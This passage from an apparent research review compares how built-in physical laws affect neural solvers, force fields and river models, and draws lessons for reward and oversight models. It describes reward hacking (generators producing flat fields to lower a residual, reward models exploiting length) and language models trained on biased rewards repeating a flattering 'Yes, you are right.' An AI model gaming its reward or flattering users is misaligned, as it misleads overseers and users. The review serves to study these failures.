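| Helmholtz | With penalty | 0.0007 | 0.236 | 1.22 | 1.18 |

Without a shift, the penalty cut the error by 63% to 83%. It still helped under a slight shift, though barely for the Helmholtz equation. Under a large shift, the penalised network did worse than the unpenalised one on two equations and about the same on the third.

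In several of these comparisons, both errors are larger than the error from predicting zero. This is true of the errors of 1.89 and 4.14, and of all the Helmholtz errors under medium and large shifts. The large Poisson shift is a fairer test, but the result depends on how error is measured. The largest error at any single point was 0.32 with the penalty and 0.72 without it. The evidence is therefore strong that the penalty stops helping under a large shift, but weaker that it does harm.

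### Why a true equation did not help

The Poisson failure is surprising because the equation gives an exact way to handle this shift. Multiplying D by five divides the solution by five. A person who knew this could take any test problem, where D is between 15 and 20, and divide D by five, which puts it between 3 and 4, inside the training range. They could then run the network and divide its output by five. Judging by the results for nearby values, the error would probably be below 1%. Switching from specific to relative humidity in climate models similarly turns unfamiliar inputs into familiar ones.

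The network did not learn this rule from the penalty. The equation holds at D = 20, but training evaluated the residual only for D up to 5. A network can keep the residual small in that range and still behave in any way outside it.

Kotchourko and colleagues add another explanation, which they call spectral overfitting. They split the errors by wavelength and found that, without a shift, the penalised network's error at the shortest wavelengths was up to 100 times lower than the data-only network's. This advantage disappeared when a shift changed which wavelengths dominated the solution. The result is consistent with the calculation above, in which the penalty weights an error by its number of cycles.

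The same emphasis on fine detail helped with noisy data. The researchers fine-tuned the networks on solutions with added random noise, which mainly corrupts short wavelengths. The penalised networks generally did better at every noise level, from 1% to 20% of the solution's variation, including on shifted coefficients. A developer who ran only the noise test might conclude that the penalty makes a network robust in general.

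Both networks were also fine-tuned on equations absent from the original training, this time without a penalty. The penalised network did moderately better on reaction–diffusion, which resembles the training equations. The two did about equally well on reaction–advection–diffusion and smooth fluid flow. On Darcy flow (fluid seeping through porous material), every network failed and the penalised one did worst. That problem has fixed values at the edges, whereas all the training solutions were periodic. On turbulent flow, with 2,048 examples, the penalised network often did worse than one trained from scratch.

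### The direction of the shift

Labels such as "slight" and "large" describe distance along one coefficient. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, tested five designs of general-purpose physics network, which predict the next frames of a simulation from the previous five. They separately varied the time between frames and the complexity of the starting state, with five levels of each, which gave 25 combinations for each of eight equations. They also compared network sizes and training data, but did not test equation penalties.

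Unfamiliar time steps raised the error much more than unfamiliar starting states did. With a balanced mix of training data, the average relative error was 0.225 on familiar combinations, 0.287 with unfamiliar starting states and 0.428 with unfamiliar time steps. For the wave equation, unfamiliar time steps raised the error to roughly nine times its level on familiar combinations.

Error was also high on unfamiliar combinations of familiar values, averaging 0.282. In the training data, simple starting states always came with short time steps and complex ones with long time steps. A network could learn to rely on that pairing, as a reward model can learn to rely on response length.

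Training on a mixture of mostly complex cases, rather than mostly simple ones, lowered the average error on unfamiliar time steps from 0.436 to 0.424. Chu and colleagues also report that the damage from this shift rose from 4.3 to 5.0 times each network's error on familiar cases. The ratio rose because familiar cases improved more, so it isn't a reason to prefer the simpler data, but the gains on familiar tests did overstate the gains on unfamiliar time steps. Pre-training on other physics data was unreliable too, increasing the error in 37.5% of the combinations of network design and equation.

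### Applying the equation to each new problem

If a penalty fails because training never evaluates it on the new input, one remedy is to use the equation again when that input arrives. Wei, Ooi and colleagues (2026) do this with NOVA, a system described in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers*. They train every layer of a network except the last on solved examples. For each new problem, they use least squares to choose the last layer's weights so that the output fits that problem's equation, boundary values and starting state as closely as possible. This step requires no new solved examples.

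In one test, NOVA and two networks that learned only from data were trained on chemical reactions that began from random states, then tested on reactions that began from geometric patterns. NOVA's typical error rose from 0.0029 to 0.0046, while the errors of the other two networks rose by orders of magnitude.

Wei and colleagues also searched through 200 architectures and chose the one that worked best after this adjustment. The architecture with the lowest training error was significantly worse than the one they chose. NOVA had both a specially selected architecture and access to the new problem's equation, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. It does show that good results far from the training data are possible when the equation is available at the time of use.

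Oversight models can use their assumptions during training or when they evaluate new answers. A penalty on the correlation between reward and length acts only on the comparisons used in training, as in the experiments by Kotchourko and colleagues. A grader that applies a rubric to each new answer is closer to NOVA, which receives the correct equation for every new problem, although the rubric may not be correct for every answer.

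### Outputs that obey the law and are still wrong

A penalty can also distort a model's outputs when there is no shift in its inputs. Bien, Darouich and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Mitigating Distributional Bias in Physics-Informed Generative Models*, studied diffusion models, which generate new samples by removing noise in steps. During training, such a model receives a noisy version of a real example x₀ and makes a guess x̂. With a residual penalty, the loss is

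‖x̂ − x₀‖² + η · ‖R(x̂)‖²

where R is the residual and η is the weight of the penalty. The model can't remove noise perfectly, so its guesses always contain some error. The same error can produce a large residual near one valid state and a small residual near another.

Suppose the real example x₀ and another valid state y are a distance of 1 apart, and the model's guesses typically miss by 0.5. The residual is ten times the error near x₀ and equal to the error near y, so its square is 25 near x₀ and 0.25 near y. Moving the guesses from x₀ to y adds 1 to the first term of the loss and reduces the second by 24.75η. At η = 0.01 the reduction is only about 0.25, so the guesses stay near x₀. At η = 0.1 it is about 2.5, which exceeds the added 1, so the loss is lower if the model guesses the wrong state, y.

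Bien and colleagues call this preference for less sensitive states "avoidance", or "leakage" when the preferred state never occurs in the data. An equation usually has many more solutions than those a researcher cares about, and the residual is zero for all of them.

They demonstrated both effects with data on a circle in ten-dimensional space and a residual that was zero everywhere on the surrounding sphere. The residual's sensitivity varied about a hundredfold around the circle. As they increased the penalty, the residual fell, but the samples left the sensitive parts of the circle and drifted away from the plane containing it. When sensitivity was constant, the samples stayed evenly spread around the circle.

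A more realistic test used the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow with steep fronts. The mismatch between generated and real fields was measured on features such as height and steepest slope, with zero meaning a perfect match. Without a penalty, the average residual was 0.25 and the mismatch was 0.12. The weakest penalties lowered the residual to 0.11 but raised the mismatch to 0.57. A completely flat field satisfies the Burgers equation exactly, and stronger penalties produced nearly flat fields, with less than a tenth of the real variation and a mismatch of 1.2.

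This is reward hacking in a physical setting, with the residual as the proxy score and the mismatch as the reference score. The equation is true, but it does not determine which of its solutions occur, so a model can improve its proxy score by producing uninteresting ones. Similarly, a reward model that checks only for false statements would give full marks to an answer with almost no content.

The proposed remedy measures sensitivity at the real example instead of at the guess:

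penalty = ‖J(x₀)(x̂ − x₀)‖² / (‖J(x₀)‖² + γ)

J(x₀) describes how quickly the residual responds to small changes around x₀, and γ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Moving the guess towards y no longer lowers the penalty for errors, because the formula always uses the sensitivity at x₀. For Burgers, this anchored penalty lowered the residual slightly, to 0.23, and the mismatch to 0.037. Lowering the residual further, to 0.11, still raised the mismatch to 0.44, so anchoring reduced the conflict but did not remove it.

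The ordinary penalty is not always harmful. On Darcy flow, a small one lowered the residual from 6.0 to 0.28 and slightly improved the match to real data. The anchored penalty left a slightly higher residual, 0.35, but matched the data better. On the plain advection equation, sensitivity is the same for every state, and the two penalties behaved similarly.

The team's last experiment generated transition states, the arrangements of atoms at the top of the energy barrier in a chemical reaction. All forces vanish there, so the team used the force as the residual. The share of valid transition states was 57% without a penalty, 36% with the ordinary penalty and 60% with the anchored one. Leakage may explain part of the drop, because forces also vanish in stable molecules. It can't explain all of it, because the typical largest force in the generated structures doubled, even though the penalty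 was meant to reduce it. The forces used in training came from another neural network, so this law was known only approximately.

### Force models that conserve energy

Hard constraints can succeed where penalties fail, as in simulations of atoms. These simulations calculate the force on every atom, move the atoms a tiny step forward in time, and repeat this up to millions of times. Neural networks can predict the forces much faster than quantum-mechanical calculations can.

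There are two ways to design such a network. A direct-force model outputs the forces themselves. A conservative model outputs one number, the potential energy V, and obtains each force from the slope of V:

force on atom j = −∂V/∂rⱼ

where rⱼ is the atom's position. If the atoms move around and return to their starting positions, V returns to its starting value. The forces therefore do no net work, and they can't create energy, whatever the network has learned. Calculating the slopes makes predictions two to three times slower.

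A particle on a spring shows what this constraint prevents. The true force is (−x, −y), which pulls the particle towards the centre as it circles. If one model makes the pull 1% too strong, the particle's energy is still conserved and its orbit is slightly wrong. A second model adds an error of the same size that points along the direction of motion, 0.01 × (−y, x). The particle then gains about 6.5% in energy on every lap, and after 100 laps it has more than 500 times its original energy. An ordinary test of force accuracy would give both models the same score.

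Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, found this kind of failure in simulated water. In a simulation with no exchange of heat, their direct-force model heated the water by about 7 degrees every trillionth of a second, while the temperature in its conservative counterpart stayed close to its starting value. The direct-force model's average error was about 30% higher (24.8 against 19.4 in the units they used), a difference that hardly suggests it would be unusable. ORB, a larger, general-purpose direct-force model that was not trained on this water data, heated the water about ten times faster than their direct-force model did.

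Researchers can remove the extra heat with a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' speeds. When Bigi and colleagues applied a strong thermostat to each atom separately, the temperature was right but molecules spread through the water about five times too slowly. A thermostat that acted on all the atoms together disturbed their motion less. It kept the average temperature of the ORB simulation within 1 degree of the target, but checking only the average would have missed that the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold.

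The gap in test accuracy can disappear. In *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025) trained direct-force and conservative versions of one network on a large set of inorganic materials. The direct-force version had a marginally lower force error, 43.6 against 44.0, but its energy drifted badly in simulations of new materials. On a set of organic molecules, the conservative version was also clearly more accurate, so its benefit is sometimes visible in ordinary tests.

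Deriving forces from an energy prevents energy drift only if that energy changes smoothly as atoms move. Fu and colleagues found that energy drifted in their conservative design when each atom could interact with only a fixed number of nearest neighbours, because a tiny movement could suddenly swap one neighbour for another. *From Evaluation to Design* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared an abrupt rule for choosing neighbours with a smooth one. The force errors were nearly identical, at 3.01 and 3.02, but the energy drift was 19.1 with the abrupt rule and 0.68 with the smooth one. A version that predicted forces directly drifted by 260,000.

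Liu and colleagues also found that when they stretched and compressed chemical bonds far beyond their normal lengths, the predictions of the conservative version without extra smoothing varied less smoothly than those of the direct-force version. Drift also depends on training. *ALIGNN 2.0* reports that an insufficiently trained network drifted over 100 times more than a fully trained one with the same architecture.

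 The fully trained silicon model in *ALIGNN 2.0* (2026) drifted about as little as established reference models.

Researchers disagree about whether greater accuracy will make the constraint unnecessary. *ADAPT* (2025) uses separate networks for energy and force, and argues that direct-force models can remain usable in some simulations if they are accurate enough. *Implicit Machine Learning Force Fields Accelerate Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2026) argues that drift limits them to runs too short for realistic work. Bigi and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as models improve, but recommend combining direct and conservative forces. In their water simulations, direct forces with a conservative correction every eighth step gave almost the same results as conservative forces throughout, and took only about 20% longer than direct forces alone.

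Energy conservation is harder to teach through training data than rotational symmetry is. Developers can teach a network about rotation by showing it rotated copies of each example. No similar way of copying examples teaches energy conservation, because it concerns how the forces at neighbouring positions relate to each other.

### The limits of an exact law

A force model can conserve energy and still be inaccurate. In the spring example, the model would conserve energy even if its pull were 50% too strong instead of 1%. A serious error in a direct-force model often makes the simulation heat up, which exposes the problem, but a conservative model can't heat up this way. Once developers build a law into a model, checking that the model obeys it no longer tells them much about the model's other errors.

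Researchers who work with simulations can find a model's errors by comparing its predictions with an independent answer, such as a numerical solution or a quantum-mechanical calculation. Developers of reward models rarely have an independent answer to check against. For example, a reward model that cannot respond to length will pass every test for length bias, even if it has other errors.

The equation experiments also test built-in knowledge under unusually favourable conditions, because the equation in the penalty is the one that generated the data. They can't show how much a slightly wrong or incomplete equation would reduce accuracy. That question arises with any data from instruments. For example, a river model can conserve mass exactly and still predict the wrong flow because the gauges missed some of the rain.

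## Tests on measured rivers and machines

Hydrologists predict a river's flow from the weather over its catchment, the land that drains to the point where a gauge measures the flow. They call this rainfall–runoff prediction, and it rests on a law that nobody disputes:

change in stored water = water in − water out

The store includes soil, snow and groundwater. Water enters mostly as rain and snow, and leaves as river flow, evaporation and sometimes underground flow. The law is as exact as the equations in the simulation experiments, but the data are less exact because instruments measure rain at only a few points and researchers estimate the rest of the catchment's rain from those. The recorded rain and flow may therefore fail to balance, even though the real quantities always do.

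### Three kinds of river model

The free network in these studies is a long short-term memory network (LSTM). It reads a year of weather one day at a time and updates a list of numbers that serves as its memory. Researchers usually train one LSTM on hundreds of catchments together and give it fixed facts about each, such as soil type and slope. Nothing in the design represents water, so the network can predict more flow than the rain could supply.

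In the mass-conserving version (MC-LSTM), each memory cell holds an amount of water in millimetres. (Hydrologists divide volumes by the catchment's area, which puts rain and flow in the same unit.) Each day, the network splits the new rain among the cells, moves water between them and lets some out. If a cell holds an amount m and the network releases a fraction o of it, then

released = o · m

kept = (1 − o) · m

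The network splits the rain among its cells in shares that add up to one, and it redistributes each cell's water the same way, so no water appears or disappears. Temperature and sunlight affect the shares but add no water. The predicted flow is all the water released except what leaves through one "trash cell", which represents evaporation and all other losses. Conservation is a hard constraint, but the network can send any share of the water to the trash cell.

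A hybrid model joins a neural network to a process model, which is a set of equations written by hydrologists. In the hybrid discussed below, an LSTM sets the parameters for 16 copies of a process model called HBV, and the prediction comes from the average of their flows. HBV passes water through four stores, or "buckets". It conserves mass, but it also fixes how the water moves, for example by making the flow out of a bucket proportional to the amount in it. The hybrid therefore contains more assumptions than the MC-LSTM, and some of them are only approximately true.

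Most of the comparisons use the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

NSE = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the flow from its mean)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and a model that always predicts the river's average flow scores 0.

### Floods larger than any in training

Hydrologists have long worried that networks trained only on data will fail in extreme events, where a model based on physical understanding might still work. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall-runoff predictions of extreme events*, tested this on 498 catchments in the United States. They trained the networks only on years in which a catchment's largest flood was no larger than a five-year flood, which a river has a 20% chance of reaching or exceeding in any given year. They tested on years with larger floods.

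The comparison included two process models: the Sacramento model, which the researchers calibrated separately for each catchment, and the US National Water Model. The National Water Model had a slight advantage because its developers had calibrated it on different years, without leaving out the large floods. Both networks still predicted the withheld years better than either process model did.

However, the MC-LSTM did worse than the free LSTM in those years, although the difference between them had been small in ordinary test periods. The constraint was true of every river and flood, yet it reduced accuracy most clearly on the unfamiliar events, where people would expect a physical law to help most.

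The conservation law itself may not have caused all of this. The MC-LSTM had 64 memory cells and the LSTM had 128, although the researchers chose the smaller number because it suited the MC-LSTM better. The MC-LSTM also has to represent every unmeasured loss through a single channel, with the same weights for all 498 catchments. A different way of building in conservation might have hurt performance less.

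### How biased rainfall misleads a conserving model

Measurement error is another possible explanation. Suppose 1,000 mm of rain falls on a catchment in a year, 150 mm evaporates and 850 mm flows out in the river. The flow measurement is accurate, but the recorded rain may not be. If storage is the same at the start and end of the year, a conserving model can predict the right flow only if its losses equal the recorded rain minus 850 mm.

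| Recorded rain (mm) | Losses needed (mm) | Result for a conserving model |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | −50 | Flow is at least 50 mm too low |
| 1,000 | 150 | Flow and losses are both right |
| 1,200 | 350 | Flow is right, but losses are more than twice their true size |

In the first row, the model can get within 50 mm of the measured flow only by sending nothing to the trash cell, as if no water ever evaporated. More years of the same data won't help. A free network can learn to predict the correct 850 mm of flow from 800 mm of recorded rain if the gauges always miss the same share of the rain.

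The hydrologist Keith Beven had suggested that this effect might explain why traditional models, which conserve mass, predict flow less accurately than deep networks. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, using two rainfall datasets, Daymet and NLDAS. The datasets differ in long-term totals, with Daymet tending to be wetter in the eastern United States, so at least one must be wrong. They trained or calibrated an LSTM, an MC-LSTM and the Sacramento model on each dataset, using 531 catchments.

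With Daymet, the Sacramento model predicted far too much flow in the east, which suggests that Daymet's rainfall values are too high there. Both networks learned to correct most of this bias. They scored slightly higher with Daymet than with NLDAS, so the more biased record was also more informative for a model flexible enough to learn the correction.

The table gives the median NSE across catchments and the mutual information between predicted and observed flow. Mutual information measures how much knowing the prediction reduces uncertainty about the observation.

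| Rainfall data | Model | Median NSE | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | LSTM | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Daymet | MC-LSTM | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Daymet | Sacramento | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| NLDAS | LSTM | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| NLDAS | MC-LSTM | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| NLDAS | Sacramento | 0.67 | 0.34 |

Frame and colleagues conclude that enforcing conservation reduces skill but explains only a small part of the gap between deep networks and traditional models. The NSE figures support this. With Daymet, the LSTM leads the Sacramento model by 0.12 but leads the network that enforces conservation by only 0.01. Measured by mutual information, however, the difference between the two networks is not a small part of the gap. It is 0.03 out of 0.07 with Daymet and 0.02 out of 0.05 with NLDAS, or about two-fifths in each case, although rounding makes these fractions rough.

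The constraint also did relatively worse with Daymet, the more biased rainfall data, than with NLDAS. With Daymet, the LSTM had a higher Kling–Gupta efficiency (another measure of fit, where 1 is perfect) than the MC-LSTM in 323 catchments and a lower one in 208. With NLDAS, the LSTM's was higher in 249 and lower in 282. We would expect this pattern if measurement error were why a true law does harm.

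This experiment mostly tested the less damaging kind of bias, in which Daymet overstates the rain. The MC-LSTM can send the surplus to the trash cell, as in the last row of the example, but it cannot make up for missing rain. Errors in rainfall estimates also tend to be larger in extreme events. This might be why the constraint reduced accuracy more in the flood test than it did here, although neither study tested this explanation.

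Another study of 531 catchments found that a physical constraint helped less as the training data grew. The same is true of a correct symmetry in linear regression.

Reward models can also combine a correct assumption with faulty measurements, but the consequences differ. In the river example, the rainfall record is wrong, but the flow record, which hydrologists want to match, is accurate. With a reward model, the faulty measurement is often the rater's choice, which the model learns to predict. A constraint that rules out a preference for length will reduce agreement with raters who favour long answers. The designer may have wanted this reduction, so a lower score on held-out comparisons doesn't show that the constraint did harm.

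### Why a hybrid predicted higher peaks

In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) repeated the flood test with the hybrid of an LSTM and HBV. They used 531 catchments and again trained only on years without a flood above the five-year level. Over the whole test period, the median NSE was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV alone.

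They then measured the percentage error on 17,580 separate flow peaks. The LSTM was slightly more accurate up to the 25-year level, but above that no model was clearly more accurate. The researchers trained each model five times from different random starting points and compared median errors for the three most extreme categories of flood. The hybrid did better in seven comparisons and the LSTM in three, with four ties. No model predicted the largest floods well, with typical errors close to 60%.

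The hybrid did have a clearer advantage on floods beyond the 100-year level in a cluster of very wet catchments in the Pacific Northwest, because the LSTM has an unintended upper limit on its output. Its last step multiplies each of its internal values, which always lie between −1 and 1, by a fixed weight, then adds up the results and a constant. For example, with three values, weights of 30, −20 and 25, and a constant of 5, the output can never exceed 30 + 20 + 25 + 5 = 80, however much it rains.

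The trained LSTM had a calculated limit of 83.9 mm of flow per day, and its highest prediction was 78.9 mm. Seven of the ten catchments with the largest errors in the cluster had floods above that limit. The hybrid and HBV could predict higher peaks because their buckets have no maximum size.

A free network therefore also has hard constraints, set by its architecture and trained weights. Because of this one, two storms that should produce flows of 100 and 300 mm would both get predictions below 84 mm. Training only on small floods made the limit lower than usual, and even then it affected few rivers. The MC-LSTM has no such limit, since its output scales with the water it holds, but it still did worse than the LSTM in the 2022 flood test.

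The hybrid underestimated the largest floods for other reasons. In two of the four extreme events that Acuña Espinoza and colleagues examined closely, enough rain had fallen, but HBV passes all the water through its buckets, which slows it and flattens the peak. The same assumption probably explains why the LSTM did better in the dry centre of the country, where rain from short, intense storms can run straight off the surface.

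In the other two events, both in Oregon, the river carried more water than the recorded rain supplied. A model that conserves mass can't reproduce such a flood from rain alone, as in the first row of the example. Melting snow could have supplied the difference, but HBV's snow component did not predict the melt. So either the rainfall record or the snow equations were wrong, and the flow data aren't enough to tell which. The researchers suggest letting the network rescale the rainfall before it enters the buckets. This would keep the equations but let the model depart from the recorded amount of rain when the data supported doing so.

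### Rivers in a warmer climate

Researchers can check a model's predictions of past floods against records, but they have no records of a future climate. They can still check whether the predictions change in a sensible direction. If temperatures rise and rainfall stays the same, more water should evaporate and less should reach the river, except where melting glaciers feed it.

An experiment by Wi and Steinschneider led to their 2024 paper, *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*. They added up to 4°C to past temperatures in 15 Californian catchments. Their LSTM had predicted past flows better than three process models, but under warming it predicted an increase in total flow in 6 catchments, while the process models predicted a decrease in all 15.

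The LSTM received physical knowledge in two ways. In the first, it was trained to predict evaporation as well as flow, with a process model's estimates as the target. It learned that evaporation rises with temperature, but its flow predictions did not fall to match. In the second, it received the estimated evaporation as an input. Estimates from the Sacramento model removed every implausible increase in predicted flow, but estimates from either of the other two process models produced more of them. The Sacramento estimates were also the closest to satellite data on seasonal evaporation, so the benefit seems to have depended on the quality of the added knowledge.

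More varied training data helped without added physics. An LSTM trained on 531 catchments across the United States predicted increases in only 27 of them, about 5%. Seventeen of those had some permanent snow or ice, so a temporary increase there could be realistic.

Getting the direction of a change right is a weak requirement, and the 2024 study also tested the size of the change. It used 212 catchments around the Great Lakes and two estimates of potential evaporation, which is how much water would evaporate in given weather if the ground never dried out. The Hamon formula uses temperature and day length, and the Priestley–Taylor formula also uses the energy from sunlight.

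The Hamon and Priestley–Taylor formulas give similar results for the past, since warm days are usually sunny. If researchers add 4°C without adding sunlight, the Hamon estimate is about 16% higher. Previous research indicates that formulas based on temperature exaggerate the effect of warming, so a plausible model should predict a smaller loss of flow when given the Priestley–Taylor estimate.

The three process models did this. Their median loss of flow was 17% to 25% with Hamon and 6% to 9% with Priestley–Taylor. The LSTM's loss was about 20% with either formula, so it was responding mainly to temperature and little to potential evaporation. The MC-LSTM also responded little to the choice of formula. Its conservation constraint requires the missing water to go somewhere but doesn't limit how much can go to the trash cell.

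Wi and Steinschneider therefore added a second constraint, which returns excess losses to the river:

flow = water released by the other cells + max(0, water released by the trash cell − potential evaporation)

If the trash cell releases 7 mm on a day when at most 4 mm could evaporate, the other 3 mm goes back to the river. With this cap, the network's predicted losses closely followed those of the process models under both formulas.

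Accuracy on past flows barely reflected these differences. On catchments and years held out of training, the LSTM had the highest median NSE, 0.68, so a developer choosing by test accuracy would have picked it. The MC-LSTM scored 0.65 and the capped version 0.66. The process models, which had to borrow their parameters from nearby catchments, scored between 0.47 and 0.50.

A more revealing test compared the water in the trash cell with evaporation estimates from GLEAM, a partly satellite-based dataset that none of the models had used in training. The MC-LSTM's median Kling–Gupta efficiency was between 0.53 and 0.57, and on some days its trash cell released two to five times the GLEAM estimate. The capped network did about as well as the best process models, which scored around 0.8. However, some of its agreement with GLEAM may arise because GLEAM uses the Priestley–Taylor formula, as the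 capped network did in this comparison.

The cap can also do harm where a correct prediction requires discarding more water than could evaporate. In the earlier example with 1,200 mm of recorded rain, the MC-LSTM could predict the right flow by discarding 350 mm. If potential evaporation were 250 mm, a cap would send the other 100 mm back to the river, and the prediction would be 950 mm instead of 850 mm. The same would happen to water that people pumped out for farms or that seeped into an aquifer. Wi and Steinschneider argue that such losses are less important in the catchments they studied. They also cite an evaluation by Feng and colleagues in which hybrids did worse than an ordinary LSTM in cold regions, dry regions and catchments heavily altered by people.

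### What varied training data could not separate

The 2024 study also applied the LSTM trained on 531 catchments to rivers around the Great Lakes. Its training data included many warmer places, so a 4°C rise stayed within the range of temperatures it was trained on. It still predicted a median loss of about 25%, far more than the process models predicted with Priestley–Taylor.

To find out why, the researchers compared pairs of catchments that had almost the same average rainfall. When one catchment was 4°C warmer than the other, it had about 20% less flow and 20% more potential evaporation, but it also received about 9% more sunlight. Raising the temperature by 4°C at a single site, with no extra sunlight, would increase potential evaporation by only about 11.5%. The network seems to have learned the combined effect of heat and sunlight as an effect of heat alone.

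Adding catchments from the same country doesn't remove this problem, because the warmer ones tend to be sunnier too. Data in which heat and sunlight vary separately would help, as would an assumption about how much each one matters. The same applies to length and quality in comparisons between answers.

The larger training set had other benefits. The Great Lakes networks became unstable when the researchers changed each catchment's fixed climate data, such as its average temperature, along with the daily weather. The networks then predicted increases in flow at 15% to 40% of sites, depending on the network and the formula. The national LSTM's predictions hardly changed when the same data were changed. It also came closer to the process models in predicting how much earlier in the year water would reach the river as snow melted sooner.

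### Was the warming test fair?

Daniel Klotz, a co-author of both flood studies, reviewed the preprint of Wi and Steinschneider's *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall-runoff projections* (2023). Klotz supported publication but objected to how the preprint presented its test of whether responses were physically plausible. The test added exactly 4°C to every day and left sunlight, wind and humidity unchanged, which Klotz argued creates weather that no catchment has ever had or will have. Statistical learning assumes that the future resembles the past, so in Klotz's view nobody should expect a network trained only on data to cope with an arbitrary change in how its inputs vary together, which is why Klotz's own group had not run such experiments.

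The published paper largely accepts this point. It states that the change to the inputs is a covariate shift, that the networks' predictions can be expected to deteriorate somewhat, and that the results of such tests may be unreliable. It recommends that future tests use climate-model output, which keeps realistic relationships between temperature, sunlight and humidity. The preprint had concluded that physical considerations "are necessary" for realistic projections, and the final version says they "may be necessary". The new title calls the work a sensitivity analysis, as another referee, Shijie Jiang, had requested.

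A third referee, Larisa Tarasova, questioned the benchmark. The process models sometimes differed more from one another than from the networks. For low flows, they differed even on whether warming would cause an increase or a decrease. Their agreement on average flow under the Priestley–Taylor formula is better evidence, but the models share many assumptions, and no measurement shows that a loss of 6% to 9% is correct.

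Reichert et al. (2023) ran similar tests and found that the size and even the sign of a machine-learning model's response to changed inputs can depend on its training data. Models with different structures could all pass a test and still differ in how much their predictions changed. Passing therefore rules out some faults but does not show that the size of the predicted change is right.

Klotz's objection is strong for forecasting rivers, because real warming will also change sunlight and humidity. It is weaker for oversight models. A test that changes one property and holds the rest fixed is close to the shifts their developers need to worry about, such as when training makes answers longer but no better, or when a user disguises a harmful request as a story.

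### Simulated data in machine-health prediction

Engineers have a related problem when they use sensor readings to estimate how much longer a bearing, battery or engine will work. Waiting for machines to fail is slow and expensive, so physical knowledge and simulated failures are attractive substitutes for real failure data. An August 2026 systematic review of machine-health prediction found that true out-of-distribution tests are rare, and that the effect of simulated data can be mistaken for better generalisation.

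Suppose a team has measured bearings at 1,000 and 1,500 revolutions per minute (rpm) and wants predictions at 3,000 rpm. It adds a physical equation to a network's loss and also trains the network on simulated failures at 3,000 rpm. This network beats an ordinary one trained only on the measurements. But the simulated failures put 3,000 rpm within the first network's training data, so the equation may have contributed nothing.

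A fair comparison would give both networks the simulated failures, then test them on real bearings at a speed covered by neither the measurements nor the simulator. Developers who train a monitor on synthetic attacks face the same problem, because the attacks in their test set may resemble the ones they generated.

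## Experiments on reward models designed to ignore known biases

Designers of reward models often believe that some features of an answer, such as its length, should not affect its score. Researchers have built such beliefs into reward models in several ways, and most report better accuracy on unfamiliar data. The strength of this evidence depends partly on whether the tests included biases that the models were not designed to ignore.

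### How preference fitting picks up shortcuts

Developers usually start from a language model that can already answer questions. They replace its last step, which predicts the next token, with a reward head, a list of weights u that turns the model's internal summary h of a prompt and answer into one number, r = u·h. They then adjust all the weights to minimise the average, over all comparisons, of

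loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula written as a loss. It is small when the formula gives a high probability to the rater's choice. Two equal scores give a loss of 0.69. When the scores differ by 2, the loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer has the higher score and 2.13 if the rejected answer does.

Suppose the longer answer wins 80% of comparisons. A model that can tell only which answer is longer can score that answer 1.39 higher, which corresponds to an 80% chance of winning and lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.50. Length is easy to extract, but judging factual accuracy may require knowledge the model lacks. Training gives weight to length even if the raters never cared about it, because length carries information about quality that the model can't judge directly. If the model could judge quality perfectly, and raters chose on quality alone, the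 weight on length would shrink to zero.

On held-out comparisons from the same source, the shortcut improves accuracy, so ordinary testing favours a model that uses it.

### Penalising named features

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, wanted a reward model whose score would stay the same if only the length of an answer changed. Training for this directly would require pairs of answers that differ in nothing but length, which are hard to write. The team used a weaker condition, that scores should be statistically independent of length. They sorted answers into bins by length and penalised differences between the bins:

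loss = preference loss + λ · Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′)

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It detects differences in spread and shape as well as in the average.

Independence is not always the right condition. Suppose good answers deserve a score of 1 and bad ones 0, and that 80% of long answers are good but only 20% of short ones are. A perfect reward model would average 0.8 on long answers and 0.2 on short ones, so it would be penalized even though it ignores length. The team also tried a conditional version of the penalty, which compares the bins separately among chosen answers and among rejected answers. If every chosen answer is good and every rejected one is bad, this penalty is zero for the perfect model.

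To test the method on sycophancy, the team added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer in 80% of training comparisons and to the rejected answer in the other 20%. They then trained language models on the resulting reward models and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 93% of prompts. That share fell to 63% with the unconditional penalty and 20% with the conditional penalty.

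That measure can exaggerate the improvement, because a model that used the phrase in 97% of its answers to every prompt would use it in all 50 answers only about 22% of the time. The user's suggested answer was also correct in the team's template, so the test measured how often the model used a phrase, not whether it would endorse a false claim.

Another test involved classifying reviews as positive or negative, with the training data filtered so that every positive review was linked to one concept, such as price. For restaurant reviews and price, the conditional penalty reduced measured bias from 18.9 to 0.5, where zero is ideal, and raised accuracy on reviews that mentioned price from 71% to 99%. On film reviews, the conditional penalty again gave the least bias for all three concepts, but accuracy on reviews mentioning them averaged only 58%, compared with 74% with the ordinary reward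 model and 88% with the unconditional penalty. Low bias alone is not a reason to prefer a model, because a classifier that guesses also has little bias towards any concept.

The results for demographic bias were also mixed. The conditional penalty reduced the average effect of gender, race and age on decisions from 0.121 to 0.084, and the unconditional penalty reduced it to 0.058. But when the prompts only implied a person's gender, the conditional penalty increased the effect of gender from 0.181 to 0.264. For length bias, models trained with either penalty generally won more comparisons than models trained with an ordinary reward model and a simple length penalty.

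In each of the four experiments, Wang and colleagues tested only for the bias they had penalised, so the results don't show whether the reward models came to rely more on another shortcut.

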